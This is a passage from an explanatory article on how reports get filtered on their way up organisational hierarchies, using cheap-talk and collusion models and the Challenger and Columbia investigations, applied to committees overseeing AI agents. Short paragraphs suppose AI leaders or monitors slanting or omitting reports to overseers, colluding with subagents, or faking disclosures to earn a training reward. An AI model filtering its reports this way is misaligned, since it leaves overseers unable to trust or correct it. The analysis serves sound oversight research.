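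Adding more groups reduces the effect of independent random errors on the average score, but not the effect of a bias that all the leaders share. If nine leaders make independent random errors of nine points, the average of their scores is typically off by only three. But if all nine lower their scores by nine points, the average is also nine points too low, and their close agreement makes that average look reliable.

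An average loss rate also doesn't show which information is missing. A leader who passes on 99 findings out of 100 has an ε of 0.01. If the missing finding is the deleted log file, the committee may make the same decision it would have made with no findings.

Many models of organisations leave out the possibility that a subgroup leader shapes a report to get a different decision. *A Theoretical Study of Organizational Performance Under Information Distortion* tested simulated organisations on a radar detection task with five sources of distortion: missing information, incorrect information, unavailable agents, broken communication channels and staff turnover. All five can occur without anyone wanting a different decision. Training reduced their effects only to a limited extent, and it should help even less against a leader who knowingly leaves information out of a report.

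In *A Theory of Bureaucracy*, a paper for the RAND Corporation, Downs (1964) assumed that officials act partly in their own interest. He expected that, under many common conditions, distortions would accumulate in the same direction as reports moved up, giving officials at the top of a tall hierarchy an overly optimistic picture that reflected their own preconceptions and wishes. He offered these as hypotheses, without data. If he was right about the direction, the models of loss per level underestimate the danger, because a top tier that allows for random errors would still be too confident that all is well.

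## When does a leader have reason to filter reports?

A leader has reason to slant a report if they want a different decision from the one the top tier would make with all the facts, and the top tier cannot easily check the report. Downs assumed that officials have aims of their own. Economists have since found that even when the top tier knows about those aims and allows for them, a small difference in aims removes a lot of detail from the reports. But in some of their models, the top tier is better off with a leader who filters than with no leader.

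### Why a leader with a different aim cannot send fine detail

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) gives the standard model. A sender knows something that a receiver does not, and sends a message. The receiver then takes an action that affects them both. Economists call a message cheap talk if sending it has no direct effect on either party's payoff and the receiver cannot check it. In a tiered structure, the leader is the sender and the top tier is the receiver.

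Suppose a leader knows how much risk an AI agent poses, on a scale from 0 to 1. The committee at the top considers every level equally likely before it hears from the leader. It then chooses a level to act on, and its loss is the square of the difference between that level and the true one. The leader's department uses the agent, so the leader wants the committee to act on a level 0.1 lower than the true one.

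If the committee believed any number it received, a leader who knew the risk was 0.5 would report 0.4. A committee that understood this would add 0.1 to every report, so the leader would report 0.3 instead, and the committee would have to add 0.2. These adjustments would never end, so the committee cannot trust any exact figure, even though the two sides want nearly the same thing.

A cruder report can be honest, because a lie would move the committee much further than the leader wants. Suppose the leader says only whether the risk is above or below 0.7. The committee acts on the average of the range, which is 0.35 for "below 0.7" and 0.85 for "above 0.7". A leader who knows the risk is 0.8 wants the committee to act on 0.7, which is closer to 0.85 than to 0.35, and so truthfully reports "above 0.7". A leader who knows the risk is 0.65 wants 0.55, which is closer to 0.35, and so truthfully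 reports "below 0.7".

The cutoff has to be 0.7 because a leader exactly at the cutoff must have no preference between the two reports. For a cutoff c, the leader's preferred level, c − 0.1, must lie halfway between the two levels the committee would act on:

c − 0.1 = ½ × [c/2 + (1 + c)/2], which gives c = 0.7.

Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4* of a course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, derives the general rule that neighbouring categories must differ in width by 4b, where b is the leader's bias. With a bias of 0.1, the two categories are 0.7 and 0.3 wide. A third category is impossible, because three widths that shrink by 0.4 each time can add up to 1 only if the smallest is negative.

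A leader who wants to play down risks can be more precise about a high risk than about a low one, because the narrower category is at the high end of the scale, where the leader would rather not report anything.

The table applies the rule to other biases. The typical error is the square root of the committee's average squared error.

| Leader wants risks treated as lower by | Most categories an honest report can have | Committee's typical error |
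|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.06 |
| 0.02 | 5 | 0.08 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.13 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.18 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 0.25 |
| 0.25 or more | 1 (no information) | 0.29 |

With a bias of 0.01, the committee's error is about six times the bias. The leader is worse off too. With a bias of 0.1, the leader's average loss is 0.041, but it would be 0.010 if the leader could make a binding promise to report every risk exactly. Without that promise, the leader is tempted to distort the figure each time a risk comes up.

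The committee's average loss is 0.031, and it could cut this to 0.010 by letting the leader decide. In this model, handing over the decision is better for the committee whenever the leader's report would have contained any information. That result depends on the committee knowing how large the leader's bias is. An oversight committee usually doesn't know this, and that uncertainty is one reason to have oversight.

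The categories in the table are the most that a leader can credibly report. Wolitzky points out that another stable outcome always exists, in which the leader's reports mean nothing and the committee ignores them. Sobel and Crawford favour the most informative outcome because both sides prefer it before the leader learns the facts. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, found errors in the original proof that such outcomes exist, but confirmed the theorem with a correct proof.

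A leader has less reason to lie about a risk when its possible values are far apart. If the risk can take only four values, 0.25 apart, a leader with a bias of 0.1 has no reason to lie, because the true value is 0.1 from the leader's preferred level and the next value down is 0.15 from it. Wolitzky gives a similar example with a bias of 0.1875, where the leader does better by lying, and notes that leaders also have reason to lie if the values are close enough together. A leader's report of whether an agent deleted a file is therefore more credible than a report of how serious the deletion was. A form with four boxes does not have the same effect if the risk itself varies continuously, because a leader can still put borderline cases in the lower box.

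Comparisons can also be credible. Wolitzky describes a model by Chakraborty and Harbaugh in which a seller earns the same from selling either of two goods. The buyer can therefore believe the seller about which is better, and this raises the chance of a sale from one half to two thirds. Similarly, a leader who wants the committee to leave the department alone may still be honest about which of two problems is worse. Wolitzky questions how robust such results are. If the leader cares even slightly more about one of the agents, that preference, rather than the facts, might determine the ranking.

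### What a second leader changes

In a tiered structure, the first leader's report usually goes to another leader, who may also want to influence the decision. Ambrus, Azevedo and Kamada (2013) studied such chains in *Hierarchical cheap talk*. They found that if everyone responds to each message in one fixed way, adding an intermediary can never improve the information that reaches the end of the chain. The order of the intermediaries makes no difference, and a more biased intermediary can only reduce what gets through.

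Suppose the first leader again reports "above 0.7" or "below 0.7", this time to a second leader who passes one of these messages to the committee. The expected risk is 0.85 after "above 0.7" and 0.35 after "below 0.7". If the second leader wants the committee to treat risks as 0.2 lower than they are, then on hearing "above 0.7" they want it to act on 0.65. That is closer to 0.85 than to 0.35, so they pass the message on unchanged. If they want risks treated as 0.3 lower, they want the committee to act on 0.55, which is closer to 0.35, so they change the message to "below 0.7". The committee then learns nothing about the risk, because it receives "below 0.7" every time.

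A second leader who is twice as biased as the first does no further damage, but one who is three times as biased blocks everything, because that bias exceeds the threshold of 0.25. Williamson's formula, in which each link loses a fixed share, describes this kind of chain badly, because one very biased leader matters more than several slightly biased ones.

A second reporting route can restore the information. Ambrus, Azevedo and Kamada's *Supplementary appendix to the paper Hierarchical cheap talk* (2011) gives an example with two intermediaries who are each biased by 0.8, far too much for either to be useful alone. Both are biased upwards, but the argument is the same for leaders who play down risks. In that case, the first leader sends the same message to both intermediaries, who report separately. If their reports disagree, the committee assumes the highest possible risk, the outcome both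 intermediaries like least. Neither gains by being the only one to change the message, so both pass it on. This works only if the committee would actually react that way and the two intermediaries have not agreed on a lie beforehand.

Intermediaries can also help by being slightly unreliable. Suppose the first leader wants risks treated as 0.3 lower. That is too large a bias for the committee to learn anything from this leader directly. A second, more cautious leader wants them treated as 0.1 higher. The formulas in the appendix then allow the following outcome:

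- The first leader honestly says whether the risk is above or below 0.8.
- The second leader passes on every "above 0.8" as an alarm, but also raises an alarm after 37.5% of the "below 0.8" messages.
- The committee treats the risk as 0.6 after an alarm and as 0.4 when there is none.

The false alarms make the first leader willing to be honest. If every alarm were real, the committee would act on 0.9, which is too high for this leader even when the risk is serious. Because some alarms are false, the committee acts on 0.6, which a leader who knows the risk is 0.85 can accept. The committee's average squared error falls by only 12%, from 0.083 to 0.073.

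Ambrus and colleagues show that nearly the same pattern arises without the second leader drawing lots, if the others are slightly unsure how biased that leader is. Alonso (2022) identifies noise as the main reason this and similar methods improve communication. *Noisy talk* studies random communication errors under the same assumptions as the risk example, and finds that a small enough amount of error can raise welfare at almost every level of bias. An organisation would struggle to use this result deliberately, because the right amount of noise depends on biases it can rarely measure, and because these models omit any harm from a false alarm beyond the worse decision.

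The designer of a structure can also choose who reports to whom. *Designing Communication Hierarchies* (Migrow, 2018) finds that a manager who wants to learn what employees know does best to divide them into groups with similar biases. The paper describes two opposing forces, one favouring grouping employees together and the other favouring separating them. A company that mixed supporters and critics of its AI agents in each group would be doing the opposite of what works best in this model.

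### When the leader and the supervised hide evidence together

Nobody in these models can prove anything, but leaders sometimes do have proof, such as a log that shows who deleted a file. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes a second family of models for this situation, in which people can withhold information but cannot lie. If the top tier knows that a leader has the evidence, withholding it achieves little, because the top tier will assume the worst. But if the top tier doesn't know whether the leader found any evidence, the leader can claim to have found nothing.

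The French economist Jean Tirole built a three-tier model around this possibility in 1986. An employer hires a supervisor to find out about a worker. The worker knows whether the job is easy or hard and wants the employer to believe it is hard, because a worker who does an easy job on those terms earns more for less effort. The supervisor sometimes finds proof and sometimes finds nothing, and the employer cannot tell which has happened. If the supervisor finds proof that the job is easy, the worker will lose money if the employer sees it, so the worker can offer the supervisor part of that money to report finding nothing. The worker has no reason to hide proof that the job is hard.

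Tirole's remedy is to pay the supervisor for disclosing damaging evidence, at least as much as the worker could offer for hiding it. Suppose a department gains 100 if evidence against its AI agent stays hidden. It cannot give the leader money, so it offers favours that cost it 100 but are worth only 60 to the leader. The committee must then reward disclosure with at least 60. If one review in 20 produces such evidence, a reward of 60 costs an average of 3 per review. The remedy costs less when it is harder for the department to return a favour.

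The committee can also reduce what the department gains from silence. If only 50 is at stake, the favours are worth at most 30 to the leader, and the committee can halve the reward. In Tirole's model, this means tying less of the worker's pay to results, which weakens the incentive to work hard. A company that stopped paying bonuses for agents in use could pay smaller rewards for disclosure, but its departments might put less effort into building useful agents.

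Rewards for disclosure work only if leaders cannot forge evidence. If leaders earn 60 for each damaging finding and can invent findings, some will do so, or will demand payment for not doing so. Rewards are therefore safest for findings that someone else can confirm from the raw record. They also won't make a reluctant leader look for evidence unless the expected reward is large enough to justify the search.

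### When the top tier is better off with a filter

Removing leaders also causes problems. In the early 2000s Google tried to do without engineering managers. Honryo and Miura (2023) recount in *Value of Middle Managers* that many employees went directly to Larry Page, one of the founders, with questions about expense reports and personal conflicts, and the experiment failed within a few months. The top tier had access to everything, but had to spend its time on matters that a manager would have kept away from it.

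In Honryo and Miura's model, a boss may have reason to keep even a very biased manager. A subordinate proposes a project, always wants it approved, and prepares a report, which takes less effort if the project is good. The manager reads the report and either endorses or opposes the project. The boss hears the manager's opinion without any effort, but has to spend effort if she wants to read the report herself. If she reads it, the manager also suffers a small loss, for example in time or in standing.

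They prove that it is never best for the boss to commit herself to reading every report, even if reading takes little effort and the manager is strongly biased. Suppose project quality is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, the existing project has quality 0.6, reading a report lowers the boss's payoff by 0.02, and the manager overrates every new project by 0.5. With no information, she keeps the existing project and gets 0.600. If she reads every report, she always chooses the better project and averages 0.660 after subtracting the 0.02 for reading. If she rejects whatever the manager opposes and reads only some of the reports he endorses, she averages 0.669. She could average at most 0.680, if she knew every project's quality without having to read.

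The boss can read fewer reports because the manager's opposition is believable. A manager who favours new projects has little reason to oppose one unless it is poor. In this example he opposes the 45% of projects with a quality below about 0.45, and the boss can safely reject them without reading the report. Without the threat of an investigation, a manager this biased would endorse those projects too, and she would learn nothing useful from him. The committee in the earlier examples could follow the same rule, accepting reports that go against a leader's known preference and spot-checking those that agree with it.

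The direction of the bias also matters. With the same existing project, a manager who underrates new projects by up to 0.2 can always lead the boss to the right decision without any reading. A manager who overrates them by 0.1 endorses everything above 0.5, so she accepts some projects that are worse than the existing one. Honryo and Miura call the sceptical manager a "tough gatekeeper". The subordinate has to put real work into the report to persuade such a manager, which is worthwhile only for a good project. A sympathetic manager would endorse the project with less evidence.

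When managers are strongly biased, the boss instead does best with one who favours the option she would otherwise reject. But in the example, the strongly biased manager would again be useless if reading a report cost more than 0.1, because checking him would no longer be worthwhile.

The top tier may itself distort information. *Organizational Structures and Manipulable Aggregate Information* (Celik, Shin and Strausz, 2017) models a company whose top management plans a project with two subunits. Each subunit privately knows whether its costs are low or high, and wants to claim they are high to receive more money. To discourage this, management plans a smaller project when reported costs are higher.

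Under centralised communication, both subunits report to management, which then announces only the combined result. If both have high costs, the plan calls for a very small project. Management would prefer a larger one, so it is tempted to announce falsely that one subunit has low costs. Each subunit knows only its own costs and will assume that the other is the efficient one. To remove this temptation, the best contract may have to set the same project size whether one or both subunits have high costs, in which case management collects information that it cannot use.

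Under hierarchical communication, one subunit reports to the other, which sends the combined result to management. The subunit in the middle knows more, so management must pay it more to report honestly, but management can then choose a different project size for each combined result. Celik and colleagues find that hierarchical communication is better when subunits are likely to have low costs, and centralised communication is better otherwise.

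When both subunits report high costs, management, the top tier, shrinks the project because it plans as if each unit cost more than it really does. If φ, the probability that a subunit has low costs, is at least one half, the extra amount is 2φ/(1 − φ) times the difference between high and low costs. That is twice the difference when φ is 0.5 and eight times the difference when φ is 0.8. The more management shrinks the project, the more it gains from a false announcement. If it could not misstate the result, centralised communication would always be better than a hierarchy in this model.

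### Where a leader's aims come from

All of these models take the leader's aims as given. An informal argument about middle managers offers one explanation of how those aims drift away from the organisation's. A person who makes a product can see whether it works, and a chief executive can see whether the company makes money. A manager between them sees neither directly, so superiors judge managers by indirect signs, such as whether a project sounds concrete and successful. Managers who are good at producing those signs get promoted and then choose people like themselves. With three or more layers of management, some managers deal only with other managers, and the criteria for promotion may lose their connection to useful work. This can happen without anyone intending to deceive, because people can come to believe in the signs they produce.

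The argument rests on anecdotes, so it does not show how common the problem is or how quickly it grows with each layer. How much people distort what they report upward has to be measured. The argument also leaves out much of what managers do, such as settling disputes between production and sales over which version of a product to make. A chief executive cannot settle every such dispute. But the argument does add a mechanism that the formal models lack. Those models start from a bias, and the argument explains how the way an organisation selects its leaders can create it.

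Training could give AI leaders a similar reason to filter reports, for example by rewarding them for satisfying readers, a danger that Critch and Krueger raised. Crawford and Sobel's result does not depend on pay, so it would also apply to an AI leader that chooses its reports for their effect on the decision. But the result assumes that the committee knows the direction and size of the leader's bias, which are hard to know in advance when nobody intended the bias.

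Tirole's remedy is harder to apply to AI, because it relies on a salary that outweighs the bribe, and an AI leader has no salary. A training reward for disclosure is the nearest equivalent, but it could teach the system to produce reports that only look like disclosures. If AI monitors pose the same risks as the agents they monitor, as *Law at the Speed of AI* warns, a leader and a subagent with similar training might also both prefer to leave something out, even without a bribe or an agreement.

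## How much do people distort what they report upward?

Researchers have found evidence that people hold back more when they distrust the person they report to, when the news reflects badly on them, and when passing something up makes work for them. They have not found what share of information is typically lost at each tier, which is the number required to use Williamson's formula. The most detailed evidence comes from the investigations of two space shuttle accidents, which followed individual warnings from one level to the next.

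### Surveys and experiments

Charles O'Reilly's *The Intentional Distortion of Information in Organizational Communication* (1978) found, through laboratory and field work, that people suppressed more information when they had little trust in the recipient, and were most likely to suppress news unfavourable to themselves. A superior who reacts badly to bad news will therefore probably hear less of it, and may assume that things are going well.

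A later study, *The Distortion of Upward Communication in Military Organizations*, surveyed senior civilian employees of the US Army about how inclined they were to distort bad news. It found no conclusive link between this inclination and either the quality of their relationship with their superior or three personality traits. Trust is only one part of a working relationship, so this does not directly contradict O'Reilly, but it is a reason not to treat his result as a general law.

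William Ouchi's *The Transmission of Control Through Organizational Hierarchy* (1978) covered 215 departments and compared two ways managers control subordinates, by judging their results, such as sales, or by judging how they work. Control by results passed through three levels with little loss, but control of behaviour did not. Ouchi studied control from above, so his survey is only indirect evidence about reports. Still, a sales figure means much the same to everyone who reads it, while judging someone's conduct depends on having watched them.

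Sah and Stiglitz's model predicts that leaders in tall hierarchies will pass more upward because someone above them will check the decision. Organisational psychologists expect these leaders to pass less upward, either for fear of criticism or because the leaders feel they have no control over what happens next. Reitzig and Maciejovsky (2015), in *Corporate hierarchy and vertical information flow inside the firm*, tested both predictions at a European consumer goods company with about 50,000 employees.

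In 2006 the company invited employees to submit ideas for improving its products and processes. A middle manager read each idea and decided whether to pursue it locally, send it to superiors who would judge it for the wider business, do both, or reject it. Nobody rechecked rejected ideas. Reitzig and Maciejovsky analysed 9,765 ideas and the 110 managers who read them. Their controls included the subject of each idea, the length of the proposal (a rough sign of its quality), and the manager's age and experience.

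Managers in divisions with more hierarchy sent fewer ideas up. One additional manager at a division's second-highest level was associated with roughly 10% fewer ideas sent up. Hierarchy had no visible effect on how many ideas managers approved for local use, so the difference was not simply due to stricter managers in the more hierarchical divisions.

The 10% applies to one more manager, not one more tier, and Reitzig and Maciejovsky expect it to differ elsewhere. Although the sample included almost 10,000 ideas, they measured hierarchy by division, and the managers came from only three divisions. They controlled for each division's size and argued against several other explanations, but three divisions are too few to separate the effect of hierarchy from everything else that differed between them. The study also cannot show whether the company lost anything, since some of the missing ideas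 may have been bad.

They then ran an experiment with 60 students to look for the cause. Each student played a manager who received ten ideas per round, half of them good, and could check six exactly. The student then decided which ideas to send to one or two computer-simulated superiors. Everyone's pay rose when the organisation avoided mistakes. The table shows how a second superior changed the number of ideas that students sent up.

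| What it cost to send an idea up | Change in ideas sent per round with a second superior |
|---|---|
| Nothing | +0.1 (not statistically significant) |
| A fine for each bad idea | −0.1 |
| A fee for every idea, good or bad | −2.0 |

The fine represents fear of criticism, and the fee represents the trouble of answering questions about an idea that someone else now controls. A second superior matters so much when there is a fee because the first superior also has to pay to pass ideas on and so tends to keep them, which leaves the student paying for ideas that go no further. Leaders can therefore withhold a great deal without wanting a different decision from the top tier, a possibility that models of biased leaders leave out. But Reitzig and Maciejovsky chose fines and fees large enough to make withholding profitable in a taller hierarchy. Their experiment shows that people respond to such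 charges, but not how strongly fear of criticism or the trouble of answering questions deters people in real organisations.

Surveys have a different limitation, because they rely on people to report their own distortion. Someone who hides bad news from a superior may not admit it to a researcher. People also can't report details they left out without noticing, so surveys probably miss most compression loss. In a laboratory, researchers know exactly what each participant held back, but the participants have no career to protect and no history with the superior. None of these studies follows a warning through several tiers to a decision.

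### Challenger: where the warnings stopped

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its two booster rockets. Two rubber rings, called O-rings, were supposed to seal each joint, with the secondary ring as a backup for the primary. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident traced the problem back nine years in its 1986 report.

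NASA, the US space agency, approved launches through a tiered flight readiness review:

- At Level IV, contractors certified their own parts in writing. Morton Thiokol made the booster motors.
- At Level III, project managers at NASA's centres reviewed those certificates. Lawrence Mulloy was responsible for the boosters at the Marshall Space Flight Center.
- At Level II, Arnold Aldrich managed the whole shuttle programme from the Johnson Space Center.
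- At Level I, Jesse Moore chaired the final review for NASA headquarters, about two weeks before launch.

Marshall also held a series of internal briefings before a booster report went to headquarters. Mulloy was a leader in the sense used here, and Level I was the top tier.

The first warnings did not get far up the hierarchy. In 1977 a pressure test showed that the joint opened slightly when Thiokol had expected it to close. Leon Ray, an engineer at Marshall, called it unacceptable to leave the design unchanged. He wrote memos in 1978 and 1979, which his branch chief signed and sent to the chief engineer for the boosters. The first warned of leaks and "catastrophic failure". The Commission found no reply to either. Ray and his chief had not shortened or softened the message, so the failure lay with the superior who received it.

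In November 1981, on the shuttle's second flight, hot gas burned 0.053 inches (1.3 mm) into a primary O-ring. NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center did not enter the damage in its problem-tracking system, and no level of the next readiness review considered it, so Level I, the top level, did not know to ask about it. Leaving out an entire finding is hard to describe as detail lost in summarizing, but there is no evidence that anyone meant to hide it.

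Headquarters did receive the most important fact in writing. In December 1982, Marshall reclassified the joint because the secondary ring might not seal once the joint had opened, which meant that a single failure could destroy the shuttle. In March 1983, Levels I and II approved a waiver that allowed flights to continue. Several managers still believed that the secondary ring would work except in rare cases, although neither the reclassification nor the waiver limited the risk to rare cases.

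After more damage in February 1984, Marshall told Level I, the top tier, that the erosion was a "technical issue". Marshall's analysis predicted at most 0.090 inches of erosion, and a ring with 0.095 inches removed had sealed in a laboratory test. Level I accepted the risk, but headquarters also rightly ordered a formal review of the joints. Thiokol sent a plan in May 1984, and headquarters let eight more flights go ahead before the full answer came 15 months later.

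The temperature warning got as far as Level III. In January 1985, NASA launched a shuttle with the joints between its booster segments at 53°F (12°C), the coldest so far. Gas got past the primary rings in two of those joints. Thiokol concluded that the cold had made this more likely, and Mulloy took its 18-page analysis, which highlighted temperature as a concern, to the Shuttle Projects Office at Marshall. By the Level I review on 21 February, a single chart had replaced the 18 pages. The chart listed the risk as acceptable, partly because of the backup ring, and left out temperature.

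This chart reduced an 18-page analysis to one page. It kept the reassuring conclusion, left out the condition that made that conclusion doubtful, and relied on a backup that NASA had officially stopped counting on. Any summary that short loses detail, but each of these changes favoured flying, so the effect was the same as deliberate slanting. Whether anyone meant to slant it is less certain, because managers at Marshall seem to have believed in the backup themselves.

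A few months later, a warning stopped at the same level. After an April 1985 flight, engineers found that the primary ring in a nozzle joint had never sealed and that gas had damaged the secondary ring. Level I heard about the failure and a proposed cure on 2 July, but not that the primary ring had lost 0.171 inches, more than twice the maximum in the latest model. Mulloy then placed a launch constraint on the shuttle, which required the problem to be resolved or justified before each flight. He waived it for every later flight, including Challenger's.

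NASA required project managers to report launch constraints to Level II. The Commission found that neither Aldrich nor Moore knew about the constraint, the reason for it or the waivers. Reporting it would have taken one sentence, so lack of space cannot explain the omission. Mulloy testified that everyone knew about the O-ring problem and that it was in the review record, but the Commission found no mention of it in the record for Challenger's flight.

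On 19 August 1985, managers from Thiokol and Marshall briefed headquarters on every known case of O-ring damage in the joints. They called the lack of a good secondary seal "most critical" but concluded that it was safe to continue flying. The Commission found that this history was detailed enough to require corrective action before the next flight. Filtering cannot explain why the flights continued, because the people at headquarters had enough information to question the managers' conclusion.

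The tracking system then made the problem less visible. In December 1985, Thiokol asked Marshall to close the problem, although nobody had solved it. Brian Russell, the Thiokol engineer who drafted the request, testified that he did so "because I was asked to do it". Marshall's system listed the problem as closed five days before the launch. Mulloy called the entry an error and said he had not accepted the request. But his colleague Lawrence Wear testified that nobody had reminded the review boards of the problem because it was listed as closed.

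On the evening before the launch, with temperatures well below freezing forecast, Thiokol's engineers raised their concerns about the rings in a 5:45 p.m. telephone conference. Judson Lovingood, a deputy manager at Marshall, understood them to want a delay and advised his superior, Stanley Reinartz, to alert Aldrich at Level II. Reinartz, however, had heard only questions that needed looking into. He discussed the concerns with Marshall's director but, as he confirmed to the Commission, made the decision himself not to take them to Level II.

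Later that evening, Thiokol advised in writing against launching below 53°F. Its managers then reversed the recommendation over their engineers' continuing objections. The people who approved the launch knew about neither the original advice nor the objections. Nobody had invited a safety representative to the conference. The joints were at 31°F (−1°C) at launch, 22 degrees Fahrenheit colder than on any previous flight.

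Reinartz's decision was the simplest form of filtering, a leader choosing not to forward an alarm. He may not have thought of it as an alarm, since he and Lovingood disagreed about what they had heard in the same call. That afternoon, the top tier had asked all its members to call if any problems arose, which left Reinartz to decide what counted as a problem.

### Two estimates of the same risk

Richard Feynman, a physicist on the Commission, reported in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* (1986) that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100 per flight among working engineers to 1 in 100,000 among management. At management's rate, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for more than 270 years and expected to lose only one. By the time the programme ended in 2011, it had flown 135 missions and lost two shuttles, or about one every 68 missions.

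The gap is probably too large for gradual softening to explain. Leaders at each of the three links between Level IV and Level I would have had to divide the engineers' estimate by ten. Managers more likely had a separate source for their figure, such as what the programme needed the risk to be. Feynman did not trace how any estimate moved through the levels, so his comparison shows the size of the gap but not what caused it.

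### Columbia: a summary of a summary

On 16 January 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off the space shuttle Columbia's fuel tank during launch and hit the left wing. The shuttle broke up on its return 16 days later, killing its crew of seven. In the first volume of its report, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) reconstructed what NASA's managers learned during the flight.

Engineers saw the strike on film the next day, but the pictures did not show how badly it had damaged the wing. A debris assessment team from NASA and its contractors estimated the damage with a model called Crater, which its developers had based on tests with much smaller pieces. On 24 January the team presented its results to Don McCormack, who managed engineering support for the mission. He summarised them aloud for the mission management team, which Linda Ham chaired.

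The loss of information began with the engineers' own slides. The title of one slide suggested that the test data erred on the side of caution, but its last lines stated that the foam that hit Columbia was far outside the range of the tests, at 1,920 cubic inches compared with three. The foam was about 640 times as large as the test piece, so the tests revealed little about it. The Board included a critique by Edward Tufte, an expert on presenting data, who objected that the slide put its reassuring message at the top and the decisive limitation at the bottom.

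McCormack told the managers that the team thought the heat-resistant tiles might be damaged but expected no burn-through, and so no threat to the flight. The uncertainty behind that conclusion received little attention. Ham sought confirmation that the damage would only mean repairs after landing, and did not ask how the team had reached its conclusion. The Board described this as a general pattern in which explanations and supporting information drop out as an analysis moves from engineers to middle managers to senior leaders.

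The distortion here came mostly from detail lost in summarizing, and a superior then did not ask questions. The evidence that anyone deliberately slanted the report is weaker. The Board found that managers were under pressure to meet a February 2004 deadline for the space station, and a serious foam problem would have delayed later flights. That gave them a reason to prefer the mild interpretation, but McCormack's summary also matched the conclusion on the engineers' slides.

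The engineers also wanted better pictures, which US military satellites or telescopes might have provided. The Board counted three separate requests, none of which led to images. Ham learned that colleagues had approached the Department of Defense, but the request reached her without the name of the person who could explain it. She tried to find out who needed the pictures, but her inquiries did not reach the debris team. She found nobody with a formal requirement and ended the effort on 22 January.

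The engineers concluded that they had to prove a "mandatory" need for the pictures, which they could not do without seeing the damage. Rodney Rocha, who co-chaired the debris team, wrote an email calling the refusal wrong and close to irresponsible, but did not send it. He later told the Board that he had not wanted to jump the chain of command. His superiors had already made clear what kind of request they would accept.

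The Board observed that the engineers had to prove the shuttle was unsafe, when NASA would normally require proof that it was safe. Under the normal rule, any level of the hierarchy could stop a flight. The reversal in effect let any level block a warning instead, even though NASA's organisation chart had not changed.

### Would the warnings have looked clear at the time?

*Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall center, summarizes the Commission's verdict on Challenger as a failure to prevent a predictable accident. But accidents look more predictable afterwards. In experiments that the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff published in 1975, people who knew how a series of events had ended judged that outcome more likely than people who did not. Investigators also work backwards from the accident, so they find the warning that mattered and may pay less attention to the many that competed with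 it. Michael Weeks, who signed the 1983 waiver for headquarters, told the Commission that the boosters had seemed among the least worrisome parts of the shuttle.

The temperature data allow a partial test of this reply. On the night before the launch, managers looked only at the temperatures of the flights with damaged rings, which ranged from 53°F to 75°F with no obvious pattern. The table adds the flights without damage. Its last column covers only the flights after NASA raised the pressure of a leak test in early 1984, a change that also increased damage. The counts in that column were made for this reference from the Commission's list of flights.

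| Temperature of the joints | All flights with damaged rings in the joints between segments | Flights since February 1984 only |
|---|---|---|
| 63°F (17°C) or below | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| 66°F (19°C) or above | 3 of 20 | 2 of 11 |

If temperature made no difference, the four coldest flights would all be among the damaged ones about once in 300 times, or once in 90 times using only the later flights. These odds somewhat overstate the evidence, because the line between the four coldest flights and the rest was chosen after looking at the data. Even so, anyone who included the undamaged flights could have seen the pattern before the launch. Nobody at NASA or Thiokol had done that analysis, so there was no clear report of the pattern for a leader to suppress. The hindsight objection is much weaker for the launch constraint and Thiokol's written advice, because both were explicit warnings at the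 time.

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan argued that managers had mostly followed NASA's rules, and that the rules and routines led them to accept a growing risk. She called this the normalisation of deviance. Engineers find unexpected damage, analyse it and conclude that there is still a margin of safety. Similar damage on the next flight then counts as normal and needs no new explanation, and greater damage widens the range of what people consider normal. She also argued that dividing work among specialists and levels hides information without anyone keeping secrets.

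The O-ring record fits much of this. The original design allowed for no erosion. By 1984 managers accepted up to 0.090 inches, and they later pointed to a test in which a ring had sealed with 0.125 inches missing. Readiness reviews concentrated on problems outside previous experience, so each flight that returned with damage made the next case easier to dismiss. Feynman compared this to Russian roulette, since surviving one round is little evidence that the next is safe. Even Roger Boisjoly, one of the Thiokol engineers who opposed the launch, testified that he had been comfortable continuing to fly under normal conditions. The Board found that managers had fallen into the same habit before Columbia's last flight. Foam had come off on more than 80% of the missions with usable pictures, and managers had come to treat it as a maintenance problem.

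Vaughan's account fits the launch constraint less well, because a written rule required Marshall to report it and Marshall did not. The Commission also concluded that NASA had minimised the joint problems in its briefings. The two explanations can each be true of different steps, and they call for different remedies. A bypass channel could have carried the constraint or the engineers' objections past Level III, but it would have done little about erosion that contractors, project managers and headquarters had all agreed to accept.

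Neither accident shows how often reports are distorted, because investigators rarely reconstruct the reports behind a flight that landed safely. Leaders may have left out just as much before successful flights, and most of those omissions may have been justified. To estimate how often filtering changes a decision, researchers would need to follow a sample of warnings chosen before anyone knew the outcome.

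## How does bad news about AI systems reach boards and governments?

A warning about an AI system usually starts with an engineer or an automated monitor at a private company, and has to go through a safety team, executives and a board committee before anyone outside hears of it. At NASA, by comparison, a warning had to get from contractors to the headquarters of a single agency. By late 2026, California required AI companies to pass on some kinds of warning, and Illinois had added a requirement for outside audits starting in 2028. Companies decide most of the other steps themselves, and outsiders usually receive an account that the company wrote.

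### Inside the company

OpenAI's published policies describe one route by which bad news can reach a board. Automated monitoring, employees or users can flag an incident, and a response team then assesses its cause and scope, according to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*. Decisions about how to release a powerful model follow the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, under which a group of senior staff, the Safety Advisory Group, recommends safeguards and executives approve or reject its advice. A board committee oversees those decisions, so it hears of a problem after two groups have already formed a view.

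These steps are company policy. California requires large developers to publish a safety framework and can fine them for breaking it, but each company writes most of its own framework. When OpenAI published one to meet this requirement in May 2026, it described some of its other internal practices as going beyond what the law requires (OpenAI, 2026). Those practices depend on the company continuing to follow them.

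In a lawsuit that Elon Musk brought against OpenAI, the company's former chief technology officer, Mira Murati, testified under oath that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had wrongly told her the legal team had cleared a model to bypass an internal safety board (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury*). This is one witness's account in a contested case.

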